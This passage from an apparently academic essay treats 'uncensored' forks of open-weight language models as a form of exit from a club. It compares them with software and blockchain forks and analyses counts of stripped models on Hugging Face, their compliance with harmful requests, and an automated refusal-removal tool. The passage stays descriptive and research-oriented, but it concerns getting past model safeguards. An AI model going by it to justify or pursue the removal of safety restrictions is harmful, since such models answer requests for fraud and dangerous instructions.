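An individual can afford the computing needed to remove a model's restrictions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200, with 2024 technology. Running a model that large is harder for most people. The most common size among the stripped versions that Sokhansanj found was 8.1 billion parameters, and 10a Labs puts 41% of its entries between 3 and 8 billion, sizes that suit laptops and home graphics cards. People without the hardware can rent access to ordinary open models online, but Sokhansanj found only one stripped version among the 529 models that one large service offered in October 2025. Leaving therefore adds a hardware cost for someone who uses a model online, but not for someone who already runs the official version at home.

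Sokhansanj also cites studies in which removing safeguards did little damage to a model's general performance. Falling behind the developer's newer models is likely to matter more than that damage. A stripped version does not change after its maker publishes it, so somebody has to remove the safeguards again whenever the developer releases a better model. This may take a practised maker little effort, but users have to wait or go back to the official version in the meantime.

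Hosting costs makers little as long as a site accepts their forks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that the site had labelled only 16.52% of them as not for all audiences. A host can also remove an account. One redistributor with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. Copies of the models remained elsewhere, so the account's owner probably lost more than its users did.

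The legal risk may be growing on paper. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that models under open-use licences account for a falling share of downloads, mainly because models whose licences include acceptable-use policies have replaced them. But people who alter models don't seem very worried. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that altered versions tend to have more permissive licences than the originals, sometimes contrary to the originals' terms. They suggest that people's preference for open source is stronger than the pressure to comply.

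Makers put in most of the effort and money needed to create a fork, while users who already have the hardware do little more than download it. If removing safety restrictions takes less effort and money, the number of makers should increase more reliably than the number of users, because users need only one good fork and many models already have one.

### Five predictions

The condition for leaving gives four predictions, and the earlier work on secession suggests another:

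1. People make more forks of a model if its restrictions are more of a burden.
2. People make more forks as removal gets cheaper.
3. People make fewer forks where leaving means losing company.
4. One departure leads to others only where company matters.
5. Rule-makers soften a restriction if members have a credible way to leave.

Whether someone makes a fork depends on how much a restriction burdens the people who most want it removed. A refusal that mildly annoys a million users might produce fewer forks than one that ruins the model for fifty skilled novelists. A survey of average opinion could therefore lead to the wrong prediction.

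The effect of other members' company on the decision to fork may be hard to detect, because people who want a model without safety restrictions can usually get one and stay in touch with everyone they know. If so, there should be many forks but almost no cascades, in which some departures lead to others. Cascades are more likely when a hosting site changes its rules, because users who move to another site take their audience and shared work with them, which gives others a reason to follow.

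A rule-maker might soften its rules because it loses something when members leave. Leeson (2011), in *Government, clubs, and constitutions*, argues that the owners of private clubs keep to their own rules because they would otherwise lose paying members. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) gives a formal example in which a governing body sets the fee for a blockchain trading system where people deposit money. The depositors can arrange in advance for their money to move to a fork automatically if the fee exceeds a threshold. A governing body that would rather avoid the fork keeps the fee below that threshold. It might not do so if many of the people who control it care mainly about the short term. The model also leaves out the development and legal costs of forking.

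Unlike these rule-makers, a developer who gives weights away loses no fee when someone removes the restriction. It may prefer to keep the restriction, which can protect its reputation, and let the objectors make their own version. The objectors may not complain much either, because if A can swap a burden of 12 for one of 0.5 and keep all the company, A has little reason to. Hirschman noticed the same thing about railway customers who switched to lorries. Easy forking could therefore leave a restriction in place for longer. Businesses that charge for access and hosts that need users to stay are more likely to soften their restrictions.

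### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the theory of clubs, is that popular models get more altered versions of every kind, including some with safety restrictions removed. When a new tool makes removal easier, people use it on whatever models are popular at the time.

Much of the evidence fits this. Sokhansanj found that the number of new stripped versions tended to jump after major model releases and that growth slowed when notable releases were fewer. 10a Labs concluded that people who make stripped versions choose Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because those models are widely used. Laufer and colleagues found that families of altered models also vary greatly in size, whether or not anyone was trying to remove a restriction. One IBM model had 146 descendants, and some other families were much larger. A simple count of stripped versions would therefore make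 the restrictions on popular models look especially unpopular, even if people disliked all restrictions equally.

Microsoft's Phi models might be an exception. Their share of the stripped versions in Sokhansanj's data fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% after that, although Microsoft kept releasing new ones. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, which would fit the prediction about cost. But these are shares of stripped versions only, so Phi may have become less popular with people who alter models.

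Both explanations predict more forks when removal gets easier, so both fit 10a Labs' finding that new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after automation. Knowing which models the extra forks came from would help distinguish the explanations. If only popularity matters, automation should increase the number of stripped versions in proportion to each model's popularity. If the burden matters as well, then among equally popular models, the increase should be larger for those that refuse more.

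The fairest measure is probably the share of a model's altered versions that are original stripped versions. Repackaged copies should not count. Suppose two models each have 1,000 altered versions, and one refuses far more requests than the other. The popularity account predicts about the same number of stripped versions of each, while club theory predicts more of the stricter one. Ideally, the same developer would have released both models at the same time and in the same size, with only the restriction changed. Both explanations predict that a popular model will have at least one stripped version, so the time until the first one appears and the number of separate makers would be more useful measures than whether one exists.

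Downloads could show how many people want a fork, but other things affect them too. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. The paper's best statistical model used features like these, along with file counts and model size. When popularity was measured by downloads, it could rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time. Researchers studying demand for models without safety restrictions would need to allow for such differences, or they might mistake downloads of a well-documented fork for a sign of anger about a restriction.

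Testing the predictions about members' company requires evidence about individuals. If a restriction splits a community, researchers should be able to find members who had been willing to stay until others left. Dated posts and account activity could show this, especially if people who depended on the early leavers left sooner than those who didn't. Popularity alone gives no reason to expect that pattern. The best evidence of softening would be a case where a developer or host relaxed a rule after users threatened to leave but before many had left, with some record of why.

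## Forks of open-source software and blockchains

Someone who leaves an open-source software project can take a complete copy of the program, just as someone who dislikes an AI model's restrictions can keep the weights. Software forks have a much longer history than model forks, and many have public records of who left, when, and how long the fork stayed active. They provide a baseline for what people do when they may lose a community by leaving but can keep what it made.

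### Why programmers fork

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, set out to list every significant fork of free software. They required a fork to have a new name, its own copy of the code, its own website and mailing lists, and developers separate from the original's. They searched English Wikipedia for "software fork", reviewed the 1,500 results, and found 235 candidates. Fifteen were not forks. Wireshark, for instance, was an existing project renamed after trademark trouble. For the other 220, they looked for the main reason for the fork, preferably on its own website.

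| Main reason for the fork | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as a feature the original's developers refused | 60 | 27.3% |
| The original's developers stopped work on it | 44 | 20.0% |
| A wish for more community control | 29 | 13.2% |
| Legal issues | 24 | 10.9% |
| A company's commercial strategy | 20 | 9.1% |
| Differences among the developers | 16 | 7.3% |
| Experiments | 5 | 2.3% |
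| No reason found | 22 | 10.0% |

Legal issues are the category closest to a dispute over a restriction, but they also include trademarks and encryption laws, so disagreements over licences probably account for fewer than one fork in nine.

The categories overlap, as Robles and González-Barahona admit. Some people forked Pidgin, a chat program, after its developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. That counts as a technical reason, although the dispute was about more than the size of the box. Someone who removes an AI model's refusals could equally say they were adding a missing feature or objecting to how the developer makes decisions.

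Two other studies, both cited by Berg and Berg, differ widely on how often disputes cause forks. Nyman and Mikkonen (2011) examined 566 forked programs on SourceForge, then a popular site for sharing code, and could identify 381 motives, only four of which were disagreements or breaches of trust. Viseur (2012) studied 26 larger and more mature projects and attributed 46% of forks to governance problems or cultural differences.

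The samples explain much of this gap. Disputes are more likely in a large project, where many people have a stake in decisions, than in a small program with one author and no community. Nyman and Mikkonen also relied on the reasons that fork developers gave, and people may prefer to announce a new feature rather than a quarrel. Viseur's percentage is based on only 26 projects and could easily have been quite different. The mix of projects also matters in studies of stripped models, since thousands of small uploads could hide a few serious splits.

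Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, studied a much larger population: 47 million copies of projects on GitHub, now the main site for sharing code. Anyone there can copy a project by pressing a button marked "fork", and most people who do so either change nothing or plan to send their changes back. To find hard forks, meaning copies that became separate projects, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs such as a new name, more than a year of activity or contributions from outsiders. They then removed copies that had attracted almost no interest or had returned much of their work to the original, which left 15,306 hard forks. They checked 300 of these by hand, and about 95% seemed to be real.

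They also interviewed 18 maintainers, the people who look after a project. More than half had first made their copy to contribute to the original, and developed it separately after the original's maintainers ignored or rejected their work. In Hirschman's terms, they tried voice before exit. Businge, Zerouali and colleagues (2022), in *Variant Forks*, found similar accounts in a survey of 105 maintainers of forks that were active alongside their originals. One had proposed a set of changes in February 2018 that drew 218 comments and was still open in October 2021. Technical reasons made up 58% of the motives in this survey, governance 24% and legal reasons 2%.

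### What becomes of the forks

Both projects were still active in 95 (43.6%) of the forks that Robles and González-Barahona studied. Only the fork survived in 29.8%, only the original in 13.8%, and neither in 8.7%. In 3.2%, the two had merged again. But in 44 of the cases where only the fork survived, it had taken over a project that the original developers were abandoning anyway. Excluding those 44 cases, both projects survived in about 55%, and the original was somewhat more likely to survive than the fork.

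On GitHub, both the original project and the fork stayed active in only about 5% of cases. About 48% of the hard forks outlived an original that had been active at the time of the split, and 44% became inactive. The difference is probably because a fork that collapses after a few months is unlikely to get a Wikipedia page. The GitHub figures also include far more small projects, where activity may depend on one person's spare time.

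The risk of forking is therefore hard to judge without knowing the project's size. Neither study tracked users, so an inactive fork may still have had many of them.

### Three changes of licence

The software cases most like an AI safety restriction are those where an owner adds a rule to a program people already use. Dawn Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* counts about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. Most of these changes did not lead to a sustained fork; Foster found only five, which came from three companies' decisions.

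Redis, a database that keeps information in memory so that programs can reach it quickly, is the clearest case of people leaving. The company that owned the project, also called Redis, had said in 2018 that it would always keep the permissive BSD licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. On 20 March 2024 it reversed that position and announced that cloud companies would have to agree terms with it before they could sell hosted versions of future releases (Redis, 2024). It complained that the largest cloud providers profited from work it had paid for. People who used Redis inside their own organisations would notice no difference.

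Several forks appeared within a day, according to The Stack's *Battle of the Redis forks begins*. Madelyn Olson, a maintainer who worked for Amazon's cloud business, started one with other maintainers that Friday. On 28 March it became Valkey, a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation named Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap among the project's supporters.

In the year before the change, twelve people from outside the company each made at least five commits (recorded changes to the code), and together they made 54% of all commits. In the six months after the change, no outsider made five or more. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies in its first six months, and 18 of them had worked on Redis.

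These people lost less than most people who leave. They kept many of their colleagues and the code up to version 7.2.4, and the company promised critical security fixes for the old versions until it released version 9. They could no longer use later versions on the old terms or put "Redis" in a product's name.

The exit model predicts a cascade of departures, but the timing looks more like a group leaving together with its employers' support. The commit records can't show whether some of the twelve would have stayed if the others had. The theory is better at predicting who made the fork. The restriction affected a few large companies, which employed people who already knew the code.

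The other two cases in Foster's study, the search program Elasticsearch and Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, went differently. The contributor counts below cover the year before and the year after each change, except that the Redis counts stop six months after it. They include people with at least ten commits for Elasticsearch and at least five for the other projects.

| Program | New licence | Fork | Who began the fork | Regular outside contributors, before and after |
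|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 February 2021 | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | Amazon | 3, then 2 |
| Terraform | 10 August 2023 | OpenTofu, 25 August 2023 | Companies that used Terraform | 2, then 2 |
| Redis | 20 March 2024 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 | Outside contributors and their employers | 12, then 0 |

Terraform's users tried voice first, with more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supporting a manifesto that asked its owner, HashiCorp, to reverse the change. When HashiCorp did not, they forked the program as OpenTofu. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Outsiders can evidently keep a fork going for at least a year without the people who wrote the program, if somebody pays for the work.

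Two of the three owners later loosened their licensing terms. Elastic, which owns Elasticsearch, added an open-source licence in August 2024, more than three years after the fork. Redis did the same a little over a year after its licence change. Both chose the AGPL, which is still stricter than BSD because it requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications.

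That sequence fits the prediction that rule-makers soften a restriction when members can leave. However, both owners waited until people had left, unlike the rulers in Buchanan and Faith's model. The forks may not have been the only reason the owners changed course. Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that such licence changes improve a company's finances, so the owners may have had little to lose by going back.

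The fork continued after Redis relaxed its license. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025, even though Redis's original author had returned to the project. RedMonk counts Amazon and Google among its customers, but the commits are public, so others can check the count. Commits don't show how many users switched to Valkey.

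### Blockchains

Losing users can be worse for a blockchain than losing programmers. Berg and Berg describe a blockchain fork as a group exit with a shared history, because both sides keep every transaction up to the split and record different ones afterwards. Some events called blockchain forks don't fit this description. Litecoin's makers copied Bitcoin's program in 2011 but started an empty ledger, so Litecoin didn't inherit Bitcoin's transactions. A chain can also divide without any dispute when two computers add valid entries at nearly the same moment, but this lasts only until the network settles on one version.

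The best-known dispute was over how much data each block of Bitcoin transactions should hold. The limit was one megabyte, and larger blocks would let the network handle more payments. Several attempts to raise the limit to between two and seven megabytes failed. In 2017 a fork called Bitcoin Cash raised it to eight and survived.

It seems odd that the biggest change succeeded. Lee, Moroz and Parkes (2020), in *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance*, offer a possible explanation. In their model, a user's payoff from a chain is

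−(θ − θᵢ)² + αG(q)

where θ is the chain's rule, θᵢ is the rule that the user would like best, and q is the share of users on that chain. G rises with q, and α measures how much people care about having others on the same chain.

Suppose the current rule is 0, a user would prefer 4, and the user would lose 10 from reduced contact with other users by moving to a smaller chain. A fork that changes the rule to 1 reduces the squared distance between the rule and the user's preference from 16 to 9. That gain of 7 is less than the loss of 10, so the user stays. A fork that changes the rule to 4 brings a gain of 16, so the user leaves. A fork that makes a small change to the rule can therefore fail even when one that makes a larger change would succeed. In the full model, the loss from moving also depends on how many others move.

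Lee and colleagues add a minimum size for a chain, because an exchange may refuse to list a currency with very few users. If a fork attracts nearly everyone, the old chain falls below that size, and even people who preferred the old rule have to switch, much as in a cascade.

A new chain also has to survive its first weeks. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of adding blocks only periodically, so a chain that starts with little computing power can be very slow until the first adjustment. Bitcoin Cash's developers included an emergency adjustment for this reason. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (2026) simulates such splits and finds that one chain can win the competition for computing power while businesses and users remain divided.

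*Constitutions and Blockchains* (2020) treats exit costs as one of the main things blockchains compete on. More recently, *Disruptive Secession Displaced* argues that hard forks have declined as the largest networks matured. Forking has become a less easy and credible way out than early commentators expected, because other businesses have built services that work with a particular chain, and each has to choose a side if the chain splits. The choice is especially awkward for companies that issue stablecoins, tokens that usually represent dollars the company holds. A fork duplicates the tokens but not the dollars, so the company can honour only one set.

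People who want different rules can now copy the code and start an empty ledger instead, or build a smaller network on top of an existing one. Some formerly independent blockchains have moved onto larger ones in this way. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* concludes that exit costs depend partly on how a network's members organise it, whereas the calculations for the club of five took those costs as given. Its evidence is a chronology of forks in the largest networks, where outside businesses have invested most, so smaller networks may not show the same decline. The threat of a fork may also be restraining developers, as in Buchanan and Faith's model.

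### What carries over to models

An AI developer would find it harder to raise exit costs in the same way. Software that runs an official model can usually also run a version with the safety restrictions removed, because the two differ only in their parameter values.

The larger difference is maintenance. A software fork needs people to fix bugs, close security holes and keep up with changes in the programs it depends on. Ten employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the code added to OpenTofu in its first year. Forks rarely share this work with the original project. Zhou and colleagues found that only about 16% of hard forks with an active original ever exchanged code with it. The developers of Marlin, a program for 3D printers, fixed one bug two years after the developers of a fork had fixed it. Businge and colleagues warn that forks can miss important security fixes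 altogether.

A finished set of weights needs no upkeep. The programs that run it do, but other people already maintain those for the official models. A version with the safety restrictions removed will work as well in two years as it did on the first day, even if its maker never changes it. However, the maker cannot copy individual improvements from the developer's next release the way a programmer can copy a bug fix.

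To keep a software fork going, programmers have to dislike a restriction enough to commit to years of work, or find companies that will pay for it. That helps to explain why so few of the licence changes led to lasting forks. One person can remove a model's safety restrictions without that commitment, so a higher proportion of restrictions on models should lead to forks.

The software survival figures are therefore a poor guide to models stripped of safety restrictions, because a program that has gone two years without an update is often failing, but a model may need no further updates. The licence cases are more useful for predicting how developers will respond to forks. Most open-weight developers receive little outside help with the model itself, so they have few contributors to lose when people fork it. In this respect they are closer to HashiCorp than to Redis.

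## Uncensored language models on Hugging Face, 2023 to 2026

If one person can remove a model's safety restrictions without committing to years of maintenance, stripped versions should be far more common than software forks, and on Hugging Face they are. Researchers have counted the site's uncensored language models three times. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and 10a Labs counted 3,471 in its survey of models and makers. The totals differ mostly because of what each count includes.

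### Three counts

All three counts are of repositories, the pages where people publish models. A repackaged copy has its own repository, so one original model can be counted several times.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 1 July 2025 | Up to 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| How they found models | Search terms, then software that traced links between models | Search terms, then filters | Search terms and known makers' accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 |
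| All models | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,647 | About 4,600 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | 2,951 | About 4,000 | 4,018 |

10a Labs' figure of 3,471 covers only originals. Adding copies and 547 blends of stripped models with other models brings its total slightly above Lin and colleagues'. Sokhansanj did not separate copies from originals, so the table uses the number of repositories in the most common format for home computers as a rough substitute. Without copies, all three counts fall between about 3,000 and 4,000.

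Some of the remaining difference arises because the studies cover different periods. 10a Labs left out everything before 2024, including the first wave of models stripped of safety restrictions, which Sokhansanj dates to the summer of 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. But unlike the other two, it covers the months after removing the restrictions became automatic.

The definitions differ too. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. Their earliest entries, from March 2022, include base models that had no refusals to begin with, and the most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. Nobody removed safeguards from these models, so they aren't forks in the relevant sense. Including them distorts the download figures more than the model count.

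Sokhansanj searched model names and descriptions for words that makers commonly use, including "roleplay". Some role-play models may just be good at fiction, and the search would miss models whose makers avoid the usual words. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on 2,436 models whose status they had already established from descriptions, and it classified 74% correctly. Their own software, which also used information about the models and training data each one came from, classified almost 99% correctly.

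Lin and colleagues compare their total of 11,598 uncensored models with more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which would make the uncensored share about 1.7%. The 700,000 figure dates from June 2024, a year before their data. By September 2025 the site had over 2 million models, according to Sokhansanj, which would lower the share to less than 0.6%. Neither percentage is very meaningful, because site totals include many models that have no refusals to remove. When Hugging Face passed one million models, for example, The Decoder listed the image generators Flux and Stable Diffusion among them.

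### What the stripped versions will answer

To test whether models labelled "uncensored" were labelled correctly, Sokhansanj ran 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on the same 50 requests, which covered fraud, dangerous instructions, prejudice, misinformation and breaches of European and Chinese rules. Sokhansanj drafted the requests with DeepSeek R1 and edited them by hand, avoiding well-known safety tests in case model makers had used them in training. GPT-5 then classified the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

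The unmodified models complied, fully or partly, with 19.2% of the requests on average. The modified ones complied with 80.0%.

The gap is large, but most of the 20 modified models had no counterpart among the five unmodified ones, so the test didn't compare the same models before and after modification. Among the five, a DeepSeek model complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj also favoured the largest and most recent model in each family that would run on good home hardware, so the 80% figure may not be typical of modified models. Some requests were "unsafe" only under a particular country's rules, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty.

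Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with different requests and scoring. The 84 uncensored models they tested answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models that still had safeguards. Both tests found a wide gap, so most of the labels are probably right.

The stripped versions still refused between a fifth and a third of the requests. Leaving is therefore worth a little less than in the example of the club of five, where a member who removed the restriction got rid of the whole burden.

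Sokhansanj also found that compliance rose least for requests involving prejudice, while for harmful instructions it rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Makers may not care much about prejudiced output and put their effort elsewhere. If so, the results roughly show which refusals burden them most, although some refusals may just be harder to remove.

### When removal became cheaper

The best test of the prediction about exit costs comes from November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusals. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quotes the head of an AI security company, who said the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could do it, sometimes in a few minutes. The company sells safety testing, so it has an interest in the problem, but 10a Labs also describes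 a sharp fall in the skill needed.

The number of new originals rose after the tool appeared, as expected if easier exit leads to more forks. 10a Labs counted about 89 a month in the 22 months before and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. None of the originals from October 2025 came from the tool, but 132 of those from November did, more than half of that month's total.

There is no control group, though, and the whole site was growing. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of models on its platform nearly doubled in a year. The midpoints of 10a Labs' two periods are about 13 months apart. If new originals had also doubled every year, the monthly figure would have risen from 89 to about 190. Growth of the site could therefore account for about 100 of the extra 250 originals a month.

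Another estimate uses the tool's share of new originals, which was 54% in early 2026. Applied to 338 a month, that is about 183 originals made with the tool and 155 made in other ways. The 155 is also well above 89, so production was rising even among people who didn't use the tool, though a little more slowly than the site grew, probably in part because some makers had switched to it.

On these estimates, the tool added roughly 150 to 180 originals a month, which is still more than the total monthly output before it appeared. The true figure may be higher, because 21% of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made, and for another 17% the type of method is known but not the tool.

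New base models could also have contributed. Sokhansanj had found that the number of stripped versions tended to jump after major releases, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. That was too late to cause the November jump, but it could have kept numbers high in the later months.

The classification is another weakness, because GPT-5 sorted each candidate only once and 10a Labs did not check the results against human judgements. A constant error rate would not produce a sudden rise. But if the tool labels the models it produces in a standard way, a keyword search would find them more easily than earlier ones. Older models have also had more time to disappear from the site, and the data exclude any that disappeared before 10a Labs collected them. Both effects would exaggerate the increase.

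NPR reports an even larger rise. Hugging Face listed about 600 models of the type the tool produces in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Some of that rise comes from makers who switched from another removal method, so it is a weaker guide to the total number of uncensored models than 10a Labs' figures are.

#### More makers, but how many more?

10a Labs says the tool increased the number of producers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. These are running totals, which can only go up, so it is fairer to compare how many new producers appeared each month. That rate rose from about 29 to about 92.

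The tool probably wasn't responsible for all of the more than 400 new producers who appeared in those four and a half months. Its users made an average of 4.6 models each, so if about 820 originals came from the tool in that time, it had only about 180 identifiable users. Some of the other producers may have used it without mentioning it in their models' descriptions. Many would probably have appeared anyway, because the site was attracting more people of every kind. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

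Lowering the cost of removing restrictions does seem to have made people more likely to remove them again. About 49% of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used methods that involve further training, even though the tool's users had had only a few months to publish a second. This fits the earlier distinction between one-time costs and costs that recur with each release, since the tool lowered both.

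#### Users did not wait for the tool

Growth in applications that use stripped models, by contrast, began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

10a Labs attributes this to a service that made it much easier to install a model on one's own computer. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the service, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

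The difference makes sense because a developer who already has one good uncensored model gains little when hundreds more appear, but gains a lot when installation becomes easier. Making these models and using them can therefore become easier at different times, and a count of forks will mainly reflect how easy they are to make.

### Popularity or burden?

It is harder to show that people fork a model more when they dislike its restrictions more. Popularity clearly explains much of which models get forked. Chinese models rose from 1% of new stripped repositories in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for most of the increase. This fits 10a Labs' view that makers choose Qwen because so many people use it.

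Qwen's rise among altered models of every kind supports this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and their derivatives, excluding repackaged copies. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

But the match is not exact, because if people stripped models strictly in proportion to their popularity, Chinese models would have the same share of stripped versions as of all derivatives. In February 2026 they had 70% of new derivatives, according to Lambert and Brand, but their share of new stripped repositories had stayed between 43% and 51% since the middle of 2025. On these figures, a derivative of a Chinese model was between a third and a half as likely to be a stripped version as a derivative of a model from elsewhere.

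Cumulative totals show the same pattern. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Based on the shares that 10a Labs gives, each family had an estimated 3,700 repositories of models with safety restrictions removed, including copies. These made up around 2.5% of Qwen's derivatives and 11% of Llama's.

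These rates are very rough because the stripped versions date from before March 2026 and the derivatives from before August, and because counts of derivatives vary. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen (Fortune, 2026), which would halve Qwen's rate. Correcting for these problems would not bring Llama's rate down to Qwen's.

Popularity alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The little evidence available suggests that Llama refuses fewer requests than Qwen, so a higher refusal rate doesn't explain it either. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models complied with fewer requests than the unmodified Llama model. If that holds generally, the burden prediction implies that people would remove Qwen's restrictions more often for its size, but they do so less often. However, the test included only two unmodified Qwen models and one Llama, and its requests may not resemble the ones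 that frustrate makers. For example, a novelist who wants a violent scene has little interest in how a model responds to a request for a phishing script.

The purposes of the other derivatives may matter more. Lambert and Brand show that Qwen's lead in downloads comes largely from its smaller models. Hugging Face reports that people use very small models for routine work such as search, tagging and processing documents. Someone who adapts a model to sort invoices adds to the number of derivatives but has no reason to remove its refusals. If Qwen has more users like this, a smaller share of its derivatives would have their restrictions removed, even if those restrictions were just as unpopular with everyone else. This is a guess, but a researcher could check it by comparing only models made for conversation or writing.

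A few makers' preferences could also shift each family's share, because 22 makers produced almost a third of the originals. 10a Labs found that one of the most prolific makers took 61% of their source models from Chinese families, while two others took 83% and 69% from Western ones.

Google's Gemma models fit the popularity explanation better. Sokhansanj found that Gemma's share of stripped versions rose from 4.2% before March 2025 to 11.9% afterwards, and suggests that makers liked its range of sizes. Lambert and Brand put Gemma at about 10% of all new derivatives over roughly the same later period. The two shares are close, so a special dislike of Google's restrictions would explain little.

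#### Why so many are small

Models with their safety restrictions removed cluster at roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Sokhansanj found about 1,750 repositories at 8.1 billion, where the count peaks. A model of that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

The small size of stripped versions is weak evidence about why people make them, because the cost of hardware probably limits users of stripped and official versions in much the same way. Exit costs could explain the size, since anyone who leaves an online service needs a computer that can run the replacement, but people who are happy with the official versions also prefer small models. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads, and those between 7 and 9 billion for a third. Automated systems inflate the downloads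 of small models, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Who makes them and what they want

Most producers in 10a Labs' survey (61%) had published only one model, and together they made fewer than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most active producers averaged almost 50 each. The remaining 390 or so averaged between four and five each and made about half of the total.

None of the three studies surveyed the models' makers, so there is little evidence about their motives. Lin and colleagues looked for stated purposes in the tags and descriptions of the models they found. They allowed a model to have more than one purpose and counted repackaged copies separately.

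| Stated purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Coding without restrictions | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

Sex and fiction are much more common purposes than hacking. Some of the more technical models come from companies that use them in commercial services for security work. But the largest category is general uncensored content, and it is hard to tell why people made those models. They may also have had one of the other purposes in mind, objected to refusals in general, or just been trying out a method.

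10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications on GitHub as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues examined 229 such applications and classified only 14 as malicious, all for adult role-play or stories. They considered most of the others benign. The two teams used different criteria, and neither could see how people used the applications.

The developer of the automated tool gave the clearest statement of motive in comments to NPR. The developer objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and finds the resulting intellectual climate "stifling". The developer also argues that unrestricted models should be available to everyone, because otherwise only the powerful will have them.

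This is a complaint about who makes the rules, as one would expect from someone leaving a club. But a tool's developer may have stronger views than most of its users. Even a maker who published 50 models may have done so for status or amusement, or because the work had become easy.

### Secession or tinkering?

People who secede normally leave together and build a replacement for what they left. Most makers of uncensored models have done neither. They publish on Hugging Face alongside the official developers, and when a new model comes out, they start again from that one. A group that had seceded from Meta would be unlikely to depend on Meta's next release.

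Few of their models are popular either. Only 8% of the models that Lin and colleagues found had more than 10,000 downloads, and fewer than 1% had more than 100 "likes". The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while a single official Qwen model had 38.4 million. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one person can download a model many times or share it with others. But if many people had permanently left the official versions, the gap in downloads per model would probably be smaller.

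The makers reuse one another's work, so they are not entirely isolated. Lin and colleagues identified 744 models that combined stripped models with others, and each training dataset that makers listed had been used in about five models on average. The makers share a craft, in which people supply data, tools and models to others they may never have spoken to. Someone can take part while still using official models and belonging to the same forums as before.

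When people who leave keep both the weights and the company of other members, the theory predicts many forks but almost no cascades, in which one departure leads to others. The counts fit that prediction, but they would also fit if people altered models for fun and had no quarrel with anyone. All three studies recorded models, not members' decisions to stay or leave, so they can't show whether any departures led to others.

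The theory does less well at predicting duplication. If a single fork can serve everyone, most people should wait for somebody else to make it. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 429 versions of Qwen 3 with safety restrictions removed, and Lambert and Brand list 66 official models in that series. If each original fork had the average number of repackaged copies, the 429 include about two originals for each official model. The duplication isn't enormous, but people who only wanted a working copy didn't need it.

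Some makers presumably thought they could improve on existing versions, which do vary in how much they refuse. Others may have enjoyed the work. For them, making a fork is partly a benefit rather than a burden, and if removing the restrictions became easier, many more forks could appear even if nobody had become unhappier with the restrictions.

Makers might behave more like a seceding group if they could no longer publish on the same sites as everyone else. The tool's developer told NPR about preparations to keep the tool available if sites such as Hugging Face take stripped models down.

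## Two restricted releases: DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

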